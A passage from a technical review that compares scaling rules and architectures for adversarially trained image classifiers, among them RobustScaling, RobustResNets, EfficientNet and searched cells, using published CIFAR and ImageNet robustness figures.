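EfficientNet's rule specifies only how to enlarge a network and takes the proportions from whatever baseline the designer chooses. RobustScaling sets the proportions directly, so it needs no baseline. Those proportions account for most of the difference between a RobustScaling network and a standard wide network.

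WRN-28-10, for example, has a depth share of 0.29. By the powers above, enlarging it with EfficientNet's constants at a fixed resolution would raise that share to 0.7 only after a roughly 1,900-fold increase in FLOPs. RobustScaling gives a share of 0.7 at about 5 billion FLOPs, the same compute as WRN-28-10.

This still doesn't show that clean and robust networks need different shapes. WRN-28-10 was not designed with a compound rule for clean accuracy, and the best shape for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same FLOPs could also be deeper. On ImageNet, the best RegNets have about 20 blocks, compared with 16 in ResNet-50 and 27 in the robust design that Peng and colleagues chose. The clean and robust searches both led to deeper networks than ResNet-50, and the robust search led to the deepest, though the two searches used different types of blocks.

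### Where the capacity sits

EfficientNet multiplies the depth of every stage by one number and the width of every stage by another, so the ratios of depth and width between stages stay the same as in the baseline. RobustScaling sets its own ratios but also keeps them fixed at every size, so enlarging a RobustScaling network works in much the same way.

Non-robust networks can also do well with a short last stage. Radosavovic and colleagues found that their best networks at high FLOPs had many blocks in the third stage and few in the fourth. Dollár and colleagues compared a RegNet scaled up from 0.5 to 4.1 billion FLOPs with one optimised by random search at 4.1 billion. The optimised network had 22.4 million parameters instead of 36.2 million, mainly because it had fewer blocks in the last stage, and its error was lower (17.7% against 18.3%). They describe this as a limitation of scaling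 every stage uniformly.

The rules differ more clearly on the width of the last stage. In the RegNet study, networks whose channels increased from stage to stage did much better than those with constant or decreasing channels, and in the best networks the number of channels grew by a factor of about 2.5 at each stage. In WRN-A1, by contrast, the last stage is narrower than the one before it.

This contrast may be specific to CIFAR. The robust ImageNet network of Peng and colleagues has a single block in its last stage, but its channels still roughly double from stage to stage. Narrowing the last stage of ResNet-50 helped in the 2021 study by Huang, Wang and colleagues, but by less than a point. Both clean and robust studies therefore support a last stage with few blocks, while the evidence for a narrow one comes mostly from adversarial training on 32-pixel images.

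### Input resolution

RobustScaling has no term for resolution, and on CIFAR there is little reason to include one. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so a larger input can only be a stretched copy. Huang, Lu and colleagues enlarged the images to 64, 96 and 128 pixels while studying filter sizes, and the networks were consistently less robust on the enlarged images. Enlarging a CIFAR image to 128 pixels gives the attacker sixteen times as many values to change without adding any detail.

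The result may not carry over to ImageNet, where a larger input usually does contain more detail. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) raised the input of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 224 to 299 and then 380 pixels. Its robust accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.8% and then 44.1%, although the attacker could change more pixels. Xie and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because larger images may allow stronger attacks during training and may give the network more capacity to represent detail.

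RobustScaling does not specify how to offset the extra computation from larger images. At a fixed FLOP budget and depth share, doubling the height and width of the input would require cutting both blocks and channels by about 37%. By EfficientNet's reasoning, the network should instead become deeper and wider when the image grows.

### Clean scaling rules under adversarial training

Xie and colleagues also ran the main test of EfficientNet-style scaling under adversarial training. They mainly studied activation functions. Replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with smooth functions such as SiLU was alone enough to raise ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%. They then enlarged the SiLU network in several ways, training each version for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at a limit of 4/255 and testing it with 200-step PGD at the same limit.

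Xie and colleagues widened the network by using ResNeXt, a ResNet variant with wider 3×3 convolutions, each split into 32 groups. They did not match the networks on compute. The table adds FLOPs, taken from Radosavovic and colleagues where available and otherwise estimated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Change from ResNet-50 | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 4.1G | 69.7% | 42.3% |
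| ResNeXt-50-32x4d | 2× wider | 4.2G | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-50, 299 pixels | larger image | 7.3G (est.) | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 2× deeper | 7.8G | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d | 4× wider | 8.4G (est.) | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 3× deeper | 11.5G | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-50, 380 pixels | larger image | 11.8G (est.) | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d, 380 pixels | all three | 70G (est.) | 78.2% | 51.2% |

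Several of these networks have similar FLOPs, which allows a fairer comparison. At about 8 billion FLOPs, the deeper network is slightly more robust than the wider one (45.5% against 45.1%), though the gap is small enough to be noise. Both are well ahead of the network with larger images. At about 12 billion, the deeper network is 1.9 points more robust than the one with larger images. The disadvantage of scaling resolution alone is probably real, and it also appeared with ReLU, where ResNet-152 reached 39.4% and the 380-pixel ResNet-50 reached 36.9%.

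The three dimensions rank in the same order as in Tan and Le's ordinary training of ResNet-50, with depth first and resolution last. These results therefore give no sign that adversarial training reverses the order, although the gap between depth and resolution is wider here.

Scaling all three dimensions gave the best result by far, but the network also used about 17 times the FLOPs of ResNet-50 and six times those of ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues did not test a single-dimension network of comparable size, so the experiment cannot show that compound scaling is better for a fixed number of FLOPs. It does show that the gains from each dimension can add up. The largest single-dimension gains in robustness were 3.7 points for depth, 2.8 for width and 1.8 for resolution, a total of 8.3, and the combined network gained 8.9. With ReLU, the single-dimension gains totaled 14.0 points and the combined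 network gained 13.3. In the 2021 grids, by contrast, combining good depths with good widths gained nothing.

Xie and colleagues also trained EfficientNets. From B0 to B7, robust accuracy rose from 37.6% to 57.0% and clean accuracy from 65.1% to 79.8%. EfficientNet-L1, a larger network not scaled by the compound rule, reached 58.0% robust accuracy, and 58.6% with a training recipe better suited to EfficientNets. B7 used roughly half the FLOPs of the enlarged ResNeXt-152, and its robust accuracy was 5.8 points higher.

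A family scaled for clean accuracy can therefore also become much more robust as it grows. But the result doesn't show that 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 are good constants for robustness, because Xie and colleagues did not scale B0 in any other way. The advantage over ResNeXt could come from EfficientNet's blocks or from the search that produced B0. The same problem affects *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which found that, at a fixed 224 pixels, EfficientNets were more robust under PGD than hand-designed networks, and pointed to compound scaling as a significant difference between them.

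These results are now mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues used PGD for their ImageNet tests, but AutoAttack has since become the standard. In 2023, Peng and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with both attacks and found scores two to four points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, so the EfficientNet figures are probably somewhat too high. The best network in that comparison, a reshaped wide residual network, reached 48.94% under AutoAttack at the same limit. It used the smooth activation SiLU but not EfficientNet's scaling rule. On CIFAR-10, the record-setting networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) still used a single widening factor for all stages, as in the standard design.

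### The missing comparison

No published study seems to fit one rule for clean accuracy and another for robustness on the same set of networks, so the differences described here are inferences across papers that used different blocks, datasets and image sizes. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared standard and adversarial training and found that extra FLOPs improve performance less under adversarial training. That finding doesn't cover how to divide compute between depth and width. Peng and colleagues measured both clean and robust accuracy for their random sample of networks, but all of those networks were adversarially trained.

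A few networks appear in both literatures, with the same data and image size. In ordinary training, Radosavovic and colleagues found that ResNeXt-50 was 1.3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at nearly equal FLOPs, while doubling the depth to ResNet-101 gained 1.8 points. In the adversarial training of Xie and colleagues, the same two changes raised robust accuracy by 0.2 and 3.2 points. ResNeXt's wider, grouped convolutions therefore gained most of what extra depth did in ordinary training, but almost none of what it did under attack. This is the most direct hint that robustness depends more on depth, but it comes from only three networks and two training recipes, and ResNeXt changes the grouping as well as the width.

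Overfitting could also explain part of the preference for depth. Bello and colleagues found that adding depth works better when networks overfit. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 often overfit, as WRN-34-R did late in its training. If overfitting is the cause, RobustScaling's shape might suit any long training run on a small dataset, and a much larger training set might shift the best shape back towards width.

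The ImageNet results in *RobArch* are some evidence against this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained those networks for only 15 epochs, and Bello and colleagues' results would favour width in training that short. Depth still helped, although the deeper networks also used more compute.

A more direct test would be to repeat the RobustScaling sweep with ordinary training, using the same networks, dataset and two FLOP budgets. If clean accuracy also peaked at a depth share of about 0.7, the rule would describe small residual networks in general, whereas a peak nearer to 0.3 would mean that the preference for depth is specific to adversarial training. Without the ten attack steps per update, the sweep would need about one-eleventh of the original compute.

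## Do the gains hold at equal FLOPs and equal parameters?

On CIFAR-10, the RobustResNets beat standard wide networks at equal FLOPs and at equal parameter counts. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both families with TRADES for 100 epochs, three times per network, and attacked them with AutoAttack. The scaling rule's share of the lead is harder to determine because the RobustResNets also have a new block.

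| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2G | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1G | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.6G | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0M | 10.8G | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
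| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9M | 19.9G | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4G | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

At equal FLOPs, the RobustResNets beat the standard networks in robust accuracy by 2.8 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.5 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100, with roughly half the parameters. The standard networks' scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points between runs, so noise cannot explain the gap. The RobustResNets did not lose clean accuracy either. On clean images, RobustResNet-A4 is more accurate than WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on CIFAR-100.

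These figures count a multiply-add as one operation. Debenedetti and colleagues list twice as many FLOPs, 10.5 billion for WRN-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16, so anyone matching networks across papers has to convert the counts first.

### Equal parameters

At a given compute budget, the RobustResNets have about half as many parameters as the standard networks, so each one has nearly the same number of parameters as the standard network one size down.

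| Pair | Parameters | FLOPs | Lead, CIFAR-10 | Lead, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A2 and WRN-28-10 | 39.0M, 36.5M | 10.8G, 5.2G | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| RobustResNet-A3 and WRN-34-12 | 75.9M, 66.5M | 19.9G, 9.6G | 3.9 points | 3.0 points |
| RobustResNet-A4 and WRN-46-14 | 147M, 128M | 39.4G, 18.6G | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |

The leads are slightly larger than before, but the RobustResNets now use twice the compute. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) warns about such comparisons. The network it finds by search has about as many parameters as the networks it is compared with but more FLOPs, and the paper infers that both affect robustness. It suggests that earlier studies disagreed about whether extra parameters help because they ignored FLOPs.

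Extra compute explains little of the gain here. Doubling the FLOPs of a standard wide network raised its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points under this training. RobustResNet-A1 also beats WRN-70-16 by 1.6 points with a fourteenth of the parameters and less than a seventh of the FLOPs, so matching the two networks on either measure could not reverse the result.

### WRN-34-R depends on which budget is matched

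WRN-34-R, a widened 2021 network with a narrow last stage, looks better at equal parameters than at equal FLOPs. On CIFAR-10, it beats WRN-34-12 by 1.3 points with almost the same parameter count, but it needs twice the FLOPs. Its lead falls to 0.6 points against WRN-46-14, which matches it in FLOPs. On CIFAR-100, it leads WRN-34-12 by 0.8 points and WRN-46-14 by a negligible 0.03.

WRN-34-R has about half the parameters of WRN-46-14 and is 2.0 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. A narrow last stage therefore saves parameters reliably, but most of the apparent gain in robustness came from the extra compute. RobustResNet-A2 is 2.3 points more robust than WRN-34-R on CIFAR-10, with little more than half the FLOPs and half the parameters.

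### The rule without the new block

The WRN-A networks are the proper test of RobustScaling because they keep the ordinary block, but there is less evidence for them. Huang, Lu and colleagues plot the networks' accuracy under the 40-step CW attack but do not tabulate it, and they give no AutoAttack scores for individual WRN-A networks. They put the rule's gain at about 2 points over standard networks, with about half the parameters.

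The paper reports that its smallest scaled network, WRN-A1, is more robust than WRN-70-16 (54.52% under CW) and similar to WRN-34-R (54.77%). WRN-A1 is therefore probably about 1.5 points ahead of WRN-28-10 (53.15%) at an equal 5 billion FLOPs. RobustResNet-A1 reaches 55.72%, 2.6 points ahead of WRN-28-10, so the scaling rule alone probably accounts for more than half of the combined gain at this size.

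The plot labels the WRN-A networks' lead at 40 billion FLOPs as 1.8 points. The matching plot for RobustResBlock has a label of 3.3 points, which equals the listed gap between the largest networks with and without the block. The 1.8-point lead is therefore probably also for the largest networks, which would put WRN-A4 at about 56.3%.

A public result with more training data is less favourable. On the RobustBench leaderboard, WideResNet-A4, which Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with extra images, scores 65.79% under AutoAttack. Two WRN-70-16 networks from other teams, also trained with extra images, score 65.88% and 66.58%. The name WideResNet-A4 suggests that the network uses the scaling rule with ordinary blocks. If so, the rule reduced the parameter count by 120 million at equal FLOPs but did not improve robustness over the best published standard networks. Differences in the three networks'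 training recipes could hide a small benefit from the shape.

### The rule and the block overlap

Including WRN-A4, at 56.3%, four networks use about 40 billion FLOPs and differ only in shape and block. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the CW attack.

| Shape | Basic block | RobustResBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (11 blocks per stage, widening factor 16) | 54.52%, 267M parameters | 57.78%, 270M parameters |
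| RobustScaling | about 56.3%, 147M parameters | 57.90%, 147M parameters |

RobustScaling adds about 1.8 points to a network with basic blocks but only 0.1 to one with RobustResBlock. Under 20-step PGD, it lowers the second network's score from 60.48% to 60.26%. For a network of this size that already uses RobustResBlock, the rule mainly helps by cutting the parameter count almost in half.

The pattern is nearly the same on CIFAR-100. Adding the rule to the block raises accuracy from 29.91% to 30.04% under CW and from 33.88% to 34.25% under PGD. Clean accuracy improves more, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. There is no AutoAttack score for the uniform network with RobustResBlock, so this comparison relies on the weaker attacks.

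Huang, Lu and colleagues' estimates also imply that the gains from the block and from scaling overlap. In their supplement, they estimate a gain of about 3 points from the block alone, about 2.5 from scaling alone and a little over 3.5 from both. If the effects were independent, the total would be about 5.5.

One possible reason is that RobustResBlock already makes a network deeper, since a signal can pass through several of its slices in sequence. When Huang, Lu and colleagues added the block's features one at a time to the uniform network, the slices were the most valuable on CIFAR-10:

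| Feature added | CW, CIFAR-10 | CW, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic block | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| Separate groups | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| Slices in sequence | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation with extra skip connection | 57.78% | 29.91% |

If the slices already provide some of the benefit of extra depth, a network of such blocks has less to gain from a rule that also adds depth. Nobody has tested this explanation.

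The rule may help more in smaller networks. A label on the plot for RobustResBlock marks a network as having seven times fewer parameters than WRN-70-16. That ratio fits the smallest uniform network with the new block, which has four blocks per stage and a widening factor of 10. If the label means that this network is at least as robust as WRN-70-16, it scores at least 54.5% under CW, and RobustScaling adds at most about 1.2 points to reach RobustResNet-A1's 55.72%. A larger gain than at 40 billion FLOPs would be plausible, because WRN-28-10 is further from the rule's proportions than WRN-70-16 is. This estimate depends on how the label is read, and the listed results cannot confirm it.

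### Robust Principles on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues also combined a new shape with other changes, but reported the effect of each step. They started from ResNet-50 and trained every version three times on ImageNet with the one-step method. The accuracies below are under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Cumulative change | Parameters | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7M | 30.59% | |
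| New depths and widths | 25.8M | 33.87% | +3.28 |
| New opening layers | 25.9M | 34.90% | +1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2M | 36.43% | +1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 26.2M | 39.65% | +3.22 |

The new shape accounts for a little over a third of the total 9.06-point gain, about as much as changing the activation. The new opening layers delay one downsampling step and output 96 channels instead of 64.

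The gain measured for each change depends on the order in which the changes were added, because their effects overlap. Applied alone to ResNet-50, SiLU gained 3.48 points, postponed downsampling 2.49, squeeze-and-excitation 2.05 and the wider opening layer 1.47. With the 3.28 from the new shape, the separate gains add up to 12.8 points, but the changes together gained only 9.06. The new shape was added first, so its gain was measured before any other change could overlap with it. Restoring ResNet-50's original shape in the finished network would show how much the new shape still contributes there.

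The increase from 30.59% to 33.87% comes at equal parameters but not equal FLOPs. Peng and colleagues do not list FLOPs, but the reshaped network needs an estimated 6.0 to 6.5 billion, depending on its exact widths, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50.

In the same study, ResNet-101, which has the standard shape and needs 7.8 billion FLOPs, scored 33.90% under the same training. Interpolating between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on a logarithmic scale of FLOPs suggests that a standard ResNet with 6.0 to 6.5 billion FLOPs would score about 32.5% to 33%. At equal FLOPs, the new shape therefore adds only about 1 to 1.4 points, and the rest of the 3.28-point gain probably comes from extra compute. However, the reshaped network matches ResNet-101's score with far fewer than its 45 million parameters.

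ResNet-50 is also a weak baseline. Peng and colleagues used the same one-step method to train RegNetX-3.2GF, a network designed for clean accuracy. It reached 33.85% with 15 million parameters and 3.2 billion FLOPs, about the same score as the reshaped ResNet-50 with about half the compute. RegNetX also postpones downsampling, so it is fairer to compare it with the reshaped ResNet-50 after its opening layers were changed. That network scores one point higher than RegNetX but still uses nearly twice the FLOPs. A good design for clean accuracy can therefore match the effect of the robust shape, though this does not refute the rule, because the two designs use different blocks.

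With all the changes and standard adversarial training, the gains under AutoAttack are large:

| Standard network | AutoAttack | Reshaped and modified version | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 26M | 34.96% | Ra ResNet-50, 26M | 44.14% |
| ResNet-101, 45M | 39.78% | Ra ResNet-101, 46M | 46.26% |
| WRN-101-2, 127M | 42.00% | Ra WRN-101-2, 104M | 48.94% |

Compute cannot explain gains of this size. Ra ResNet-50 beats WRN-101-2, which needs about 23 billion FLOPs, by 2.1 points. The full set of changes clearly works on ImageNet, but it is unknown how much of the 6.5 to 9.2 point gain comes from the network's shape, because the step-by-step test used the one-step method and PGD.

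### Robust Principles on CIFAR

Peng and colleagues' CIFAR networks match the standard ones in parameter count but need far more compute, because more of their parameters are in the first two stages. The FLOPs in this table are estimates from the published depths and widths, and the gains are in points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Parameters | FLOPs, standard | FLOPs, modified | Gain, standard training | Gain, TRADES | Gain, 1M generated images |
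|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27M (WRN-22-10) | 3.8G | 7.7G | +2.92 | +0.65 | |
| 37M (WRN-28-10) | 5.2G | 9.8G | +3.51 | +0.31 | +3.45 |
| 67M (WRN-34-12) | 9.6G | 16.2G | +2.43 | | +2.88 |
| 267M (WRN-70-16) | 38.8G | 60.5G | +1.94 | | +1.31 |

"Standard training" means adversarial training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For the last column, Peng and colleagues added a million images from a diffusion model to the training set and trained for 400 epochs.

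Ra WRN-28-10 and the standard WRN-34-12 have nearly equal FLOPs, at about 9.8 billion and 9.6 billion. On CIFAR-10, Ra WRN-28-10 leads by 2.6 points under standard training (51.96% against 49.35%) and by 2.3 points with generated images (65.11% against 62.83%). On CIFAR-100 the leads are 1.5 and 1.6 points. Matching FLOPs instead of parameters removes between a quarter and a third of the CIFAR-10 gain, but Ra WRN-28-10 still leads with little more than half the parameters of WRN-34-12.

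The small gain under TRADES does not hold. Peng and colleagues have no TRADES result for WRN-34-12, but Huang, Lu and colleagues measured 51.97% for it, only 0.13 points below Ra WRN-28-10. The largest modified network also lacks a baseline at equal FLOPs. It uses 1.6 times the compute of WRN-70-16, so extra compute may explain part of its 1.31-point lead. All these gains also include the effects of squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, and Peng and colleagues did not measure the effect of shape alone on CIFAR.

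### How the gains change with training

Peng and colleagues describe their CIFAR gains as a consistent 1 to 3 points, but their results range from 0.3 to 3.5. Most of this variation comes from the training method. Switching from standard training to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.3 points for WRN-28-10 but by only 0.14 for Ra WRN-28-10, so the modified architecture and the TRADES loss seem to be substitutes. This fits the 2021 evidence that reshaping a wide network can act partly like stronger regularisation.

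The RobustResNets show a similar pattern. The table gives their lead over standard networks with about the same FLOPs on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Attack | Lead at 5G | Lead at 40G | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CW | 5.1 | 7.3 | Rerun |
| MART | CW | 1.5 | 3.2 | Rerun |
| TRADES | CW | 2.6 | 3.4 | Rerun |
| TRADES | AutoAttack | 2.8 | 3.5 | Rerun |
| 400 epochs with CutMix | AutoAttack | 1.9 | 1.0 | Published |
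| 500,000 extra images | AutoAttack | 0.9 | | Published |

The 7.3-point lead probably overstates the typical gain. With standard training, WRN-70-16 scored 3.6 points lower under CW than under PGD, while the other standard networks scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower. Under PGD, the RobustResNets led by close to 5 points at every size.

The longer recipe adds weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Under this recipe, RobustResNet-A1 reaches 59.39%, compared with 57.50% for WRN-28-10, and RobustResNet-A4 reaches 61.10%, compared with 60.07% for WRN-70-16. The lead at 40 billion FLOPs shrinks because the longer recipe helps the large standard network most. WRN-70-16 is 1.1 points ahead of WRN-28-10 under the short TRADES recipe and 2.6 points ahead under the longer one, while the gap between RobustResNet-A1 and A4 hardly changes.

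A one-point lead can still mean a large saving in compute, because standard networks improve so slowly with size. Under the longer recipe, RobustResNet-A2 scores 60.00%, level with WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the FLOPs and about a seventh of the parameters.

With generated images, the gains reported by Peng and colleagues also shrink as networks grow, from 3.45 points to 2.88 and then 1.31. When they used 50 million images instead of one million, Ra WRN-70-16 reached 71.07% and WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%, a lead of 0.38 points at 1.6 times the FLOPs. Under PGD, a weaker attack, the lead was 1.39 points, more than three times as large.

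### Rerun and copied baselines

The TRADES results are the most trustworthy because Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both the RobustResNets and the baselines themselves. Peng and colleagues separately trained the main baseline, WRN-28-10, with the same loss and got 51.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, within 0.13 points of the 51.66% that Huang, Lu and colleagues got. The RobustResNets' lead therefore does not come from a poorly trained baseline.

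The baselines for the longer recipe and the extra images are published results from other groups. In the comparison with 500,000 extra images, RobustResNet-A1 scores 63.70%, while four versions of WRN-28-10 from different papers score 59.53%, 60.04%, 62.50% and 62.80%. All four have the same architecture, so their 3.3-point spread comes from training alone. RobustResNet-A1's 0.9-point lead over the best of them could easily come from training details too. RobustBench also lists WRN-34-R at 61.56% without weight averaging and 62.54% with it, a difference about as large as RobustResNet-A1's lead.

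Peng and colleagues' baseline with 50 million images matches the leaderboard entry for WRN-70-16 to the second decimal in clean and robust accuracy, so they probably copied the numbers from there. A 0.38-point difference between networks trained by different teams is weak evidence that the architecture helps.

They also compare Ra WRN-34-12 with WRN-34-R under standard training. Ra WRN-34-12 is 1.75 points more accurate under AutoAttack (51.78% against 50.03%) and uses fewer FLOPs (an estimated 16.2 billion against 19.1 billion), but its clean accuracy is 1.35 points lower. Their PGD score for WRN-34-R, 55.35%, matches the one from the 2021 study, so these two models were probably trained with different code too.

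Independent tests of the scaling rule itself are scarce. The RobustResNets and WRN-34-R have become baselines for later work, including *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Those comparisons help in judging whole architectures, but separating the rule's effect from the block's requires the WRN-A networks, and results for those seem to come only from the team that proposed them. Rerunning WRN-A1 and WRN-28-10 under one modern training recipe, with AutoAttack and several seeds, would answer much of the question with modest compute.

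### Memory and running time

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Huang, Lu and colleagues report latency, memory use or training time. The table extends the earlier memory estimate for WRN-A1 to other networks by counting the values that the convolutions inside their blocks output for one CIFAR image.

| Network | FLOPs | Parameters | Output values | Convolutions in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2G | 36.5M | 2.3M | 24 |
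| WRN-A1 | 5.1G | 18.7M | 4.1M | 70 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 5.1G | 19.2M | 16.3M | 105 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8G | 267M | 10.1M | 66 |
| WRN-A4 | 40.4G | 147M | 15.9M | 136 |
| Uniform with RobustResBlock | 39.3G | 270M | 40.4M | 99 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 39.4G | 147M | 63.6M | 204 |

RobustScaling alone increases the number of stored values 1.8-fold, but this increase shrinks to 1.6-fold at 40 billion FLOPs. RobustResBlock increases the number fourfold. At each position, a basic block with $c$ channels outputs $c$ values from each of its two convolutions, or $2c$ in total. The matching RobustResBlock has about the same weights and FLOPs, but its three convolutions output $2c$, $2c$ and $4c$ values, or $8c$ in total. The two effects multiply, so RobustResNet-A1 has about seven times as many output values as WRN-28-10.

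During training, the memory needed for layer outputs can outweigh the saving from fewer parameters. With 32-bit numbers and a batch of 128 images, the outputs take about 5 gigabytes in WRN-70-16 and about 33 in RobustResNet-A4. RobustResNet-A4 has 120 million fewer parameters, but this saves only about 1.4 gigabytes, counting each weight, its gradient and its momentum. Even WRN-A4, which uses basic blocks, needs about 3 gigabytes more than WRN-70-16 for its outputs. Lower precision or recomputing some outputs during the backward pass would reduce these totals. A finished network that only classifies images can discard most outputs immediately, so the smaller parameter count matters more.

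The modified CIFAR networks of Peng and colleagues also need more memory. Ra WRN-28-10 produces about 2.6 times as many output values as WRN-28-10, and Ra WRN-70-16 about 2.1 times as many as WRN-70-16. Their smooth activation, SiLU, may increase memory use further. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GELU, another smooth activation, needs about 1.5 times the memory of ReLU, and SiLU probably needs about as much as GELU.

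Running time is harder to predict, but judging by Dollár and colleagues' results on activations, the RobustResNets are probably considerably slower than standard networks with equal FLOPs. They also run more operations in sequence. The table counts RobustResBlock's sliced convolution as one step, but its slices depend on each other, so RobustResNet-A1 runs more than 300 convolutions in sequence. A team with a fixed number of training hours should time RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10 on its own hardware before choosing between them, because the slower network would get fewer epochs.

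## Automated search as a test of fixed rules

For a given FLOP target, RobustScaling produces the same network whatever the dataset or attack. Architecture search can test whether this fixed rule is good enough. In a search, a program proposes many networks, estimates how robust each one is and uses the results to propose better ones. If a search using the same budget, block and training found better shapes, and those shapes changed with the task, the 7:3 ratio would be at best a good default.

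The RobustResNets beat several older networks found by automated search, but a 2024 search reportedly found networks about three points more robust than the RobustResNets. That search changed more than depth and width, and some of its reported numbers don't look like the results of direct attacks.

### Searched cells at 5 billion FLOPs

Most searches for robust networks design a cell, a small module of connected operations that the network repeats. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo et al., 2020) found the RobNet family by adversarially training a supernet, one large network that contains all the candidate cells, and then testing parts of it. Two later searches, AdvRush and RACL, adjust the cell by gradient descent. AdvRush favours cells whose loss changes smoothly with the input, and RACL favours cells with a low Lipschitz constant.

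Huang, Lu and colleagues compared one network from each search with RobustResNet-A1 at about 5 billion FLOPs. They trained all four with TRADES and three seeds, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3M | 5.10G | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5M | 4.93G | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | 32.6M | 4.97G | 52.90% | 25.27% |
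| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.11G | 54.42% | 26.75% |

RobustResNet-A1 leads the best searched network by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, with about 40% fewer parameters. Seed noise is only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Part of the lead comes from RobustResBlock, but the scaling rule alone seems to be enough for a lead on CIFAR-10. WRN-A1, which has ordinary blocks, scores at least 54.5% under the CW attack, compared with 53.27% for AdvRush and 53.22% for RACL.

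This only partly tests the rule, because the searches chose the wiring inside the cell and left depth and width to human designers. To reach 5 billion FLOPs, Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated each cell seven times and widened it, using 96 starting channels for AdvRush and 104 for RACL. A different split between repetitions and channels, or a smaller last stage, might have made the same cells more robust.

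Architecture datasets built on NAS-Bench-201 have the same limitation. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the clean and robust accuracy of 6,466 adversarially trained networks. The networks differ only in which of five operations each of the cell's six connections uses, so the dataset cannot show whether a deeper, narrower network would do better.

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* goes a little further, using different cells early and late in the network. The three stages of the network it searches have 24, 48 and 48 channels, rather than the usual doubling at each stage. In a wide residual network, those counts would give widening factors in the ratio 2:2:1, close to RobustScaling's 2:2.5:1. This is only modest support for RobustScaling, because the researchers fixed the proportions before the search and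 took the idea partly from the 2021 grid experiments. Their network scored 52.66% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.28% for AdvRush, but used nearly twice as many FLOPs as AdvRush.

A weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. In the same comparison, ABanditNAS, another searched network, kept 50.51% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 16.03% under AutoAttack.

### Does the best design change with size?

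Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, asked whether the best cell for a small network is still the best when the network is widened. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, they list about twice as many FLOPs for the same network as the other papers do (10.2 billion instead of 5.1 billion for RobNet-large-v2), so the FLOPs below are half of theirs.

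An ordinary supernet search can't determine which wiring is best at a fixed compute budget, because different wirings use different amounts of compute. With 44 starting channels, the candidates ranged from about 0.15 to 0.67 billion FLOPs. The search tends to pick those that use more compute, which may no longer be best when every candidate has the same budget.

Ning and colleagues therefore trained eight supernets, with 12 to 64 starting channels, and scored each wiring in all of them. The score $r$ is the average of clean and robust accuracy. They fitted a curve that levels off as FLOPs $F$ increase,

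$$r(F)=\frac{a}{1+(F/e^{b})^{c}},$$

and used it to estimate the score at the target budget. When they left out one supernet and predicted its scores from the others, the rank correlation averaged 0.92.

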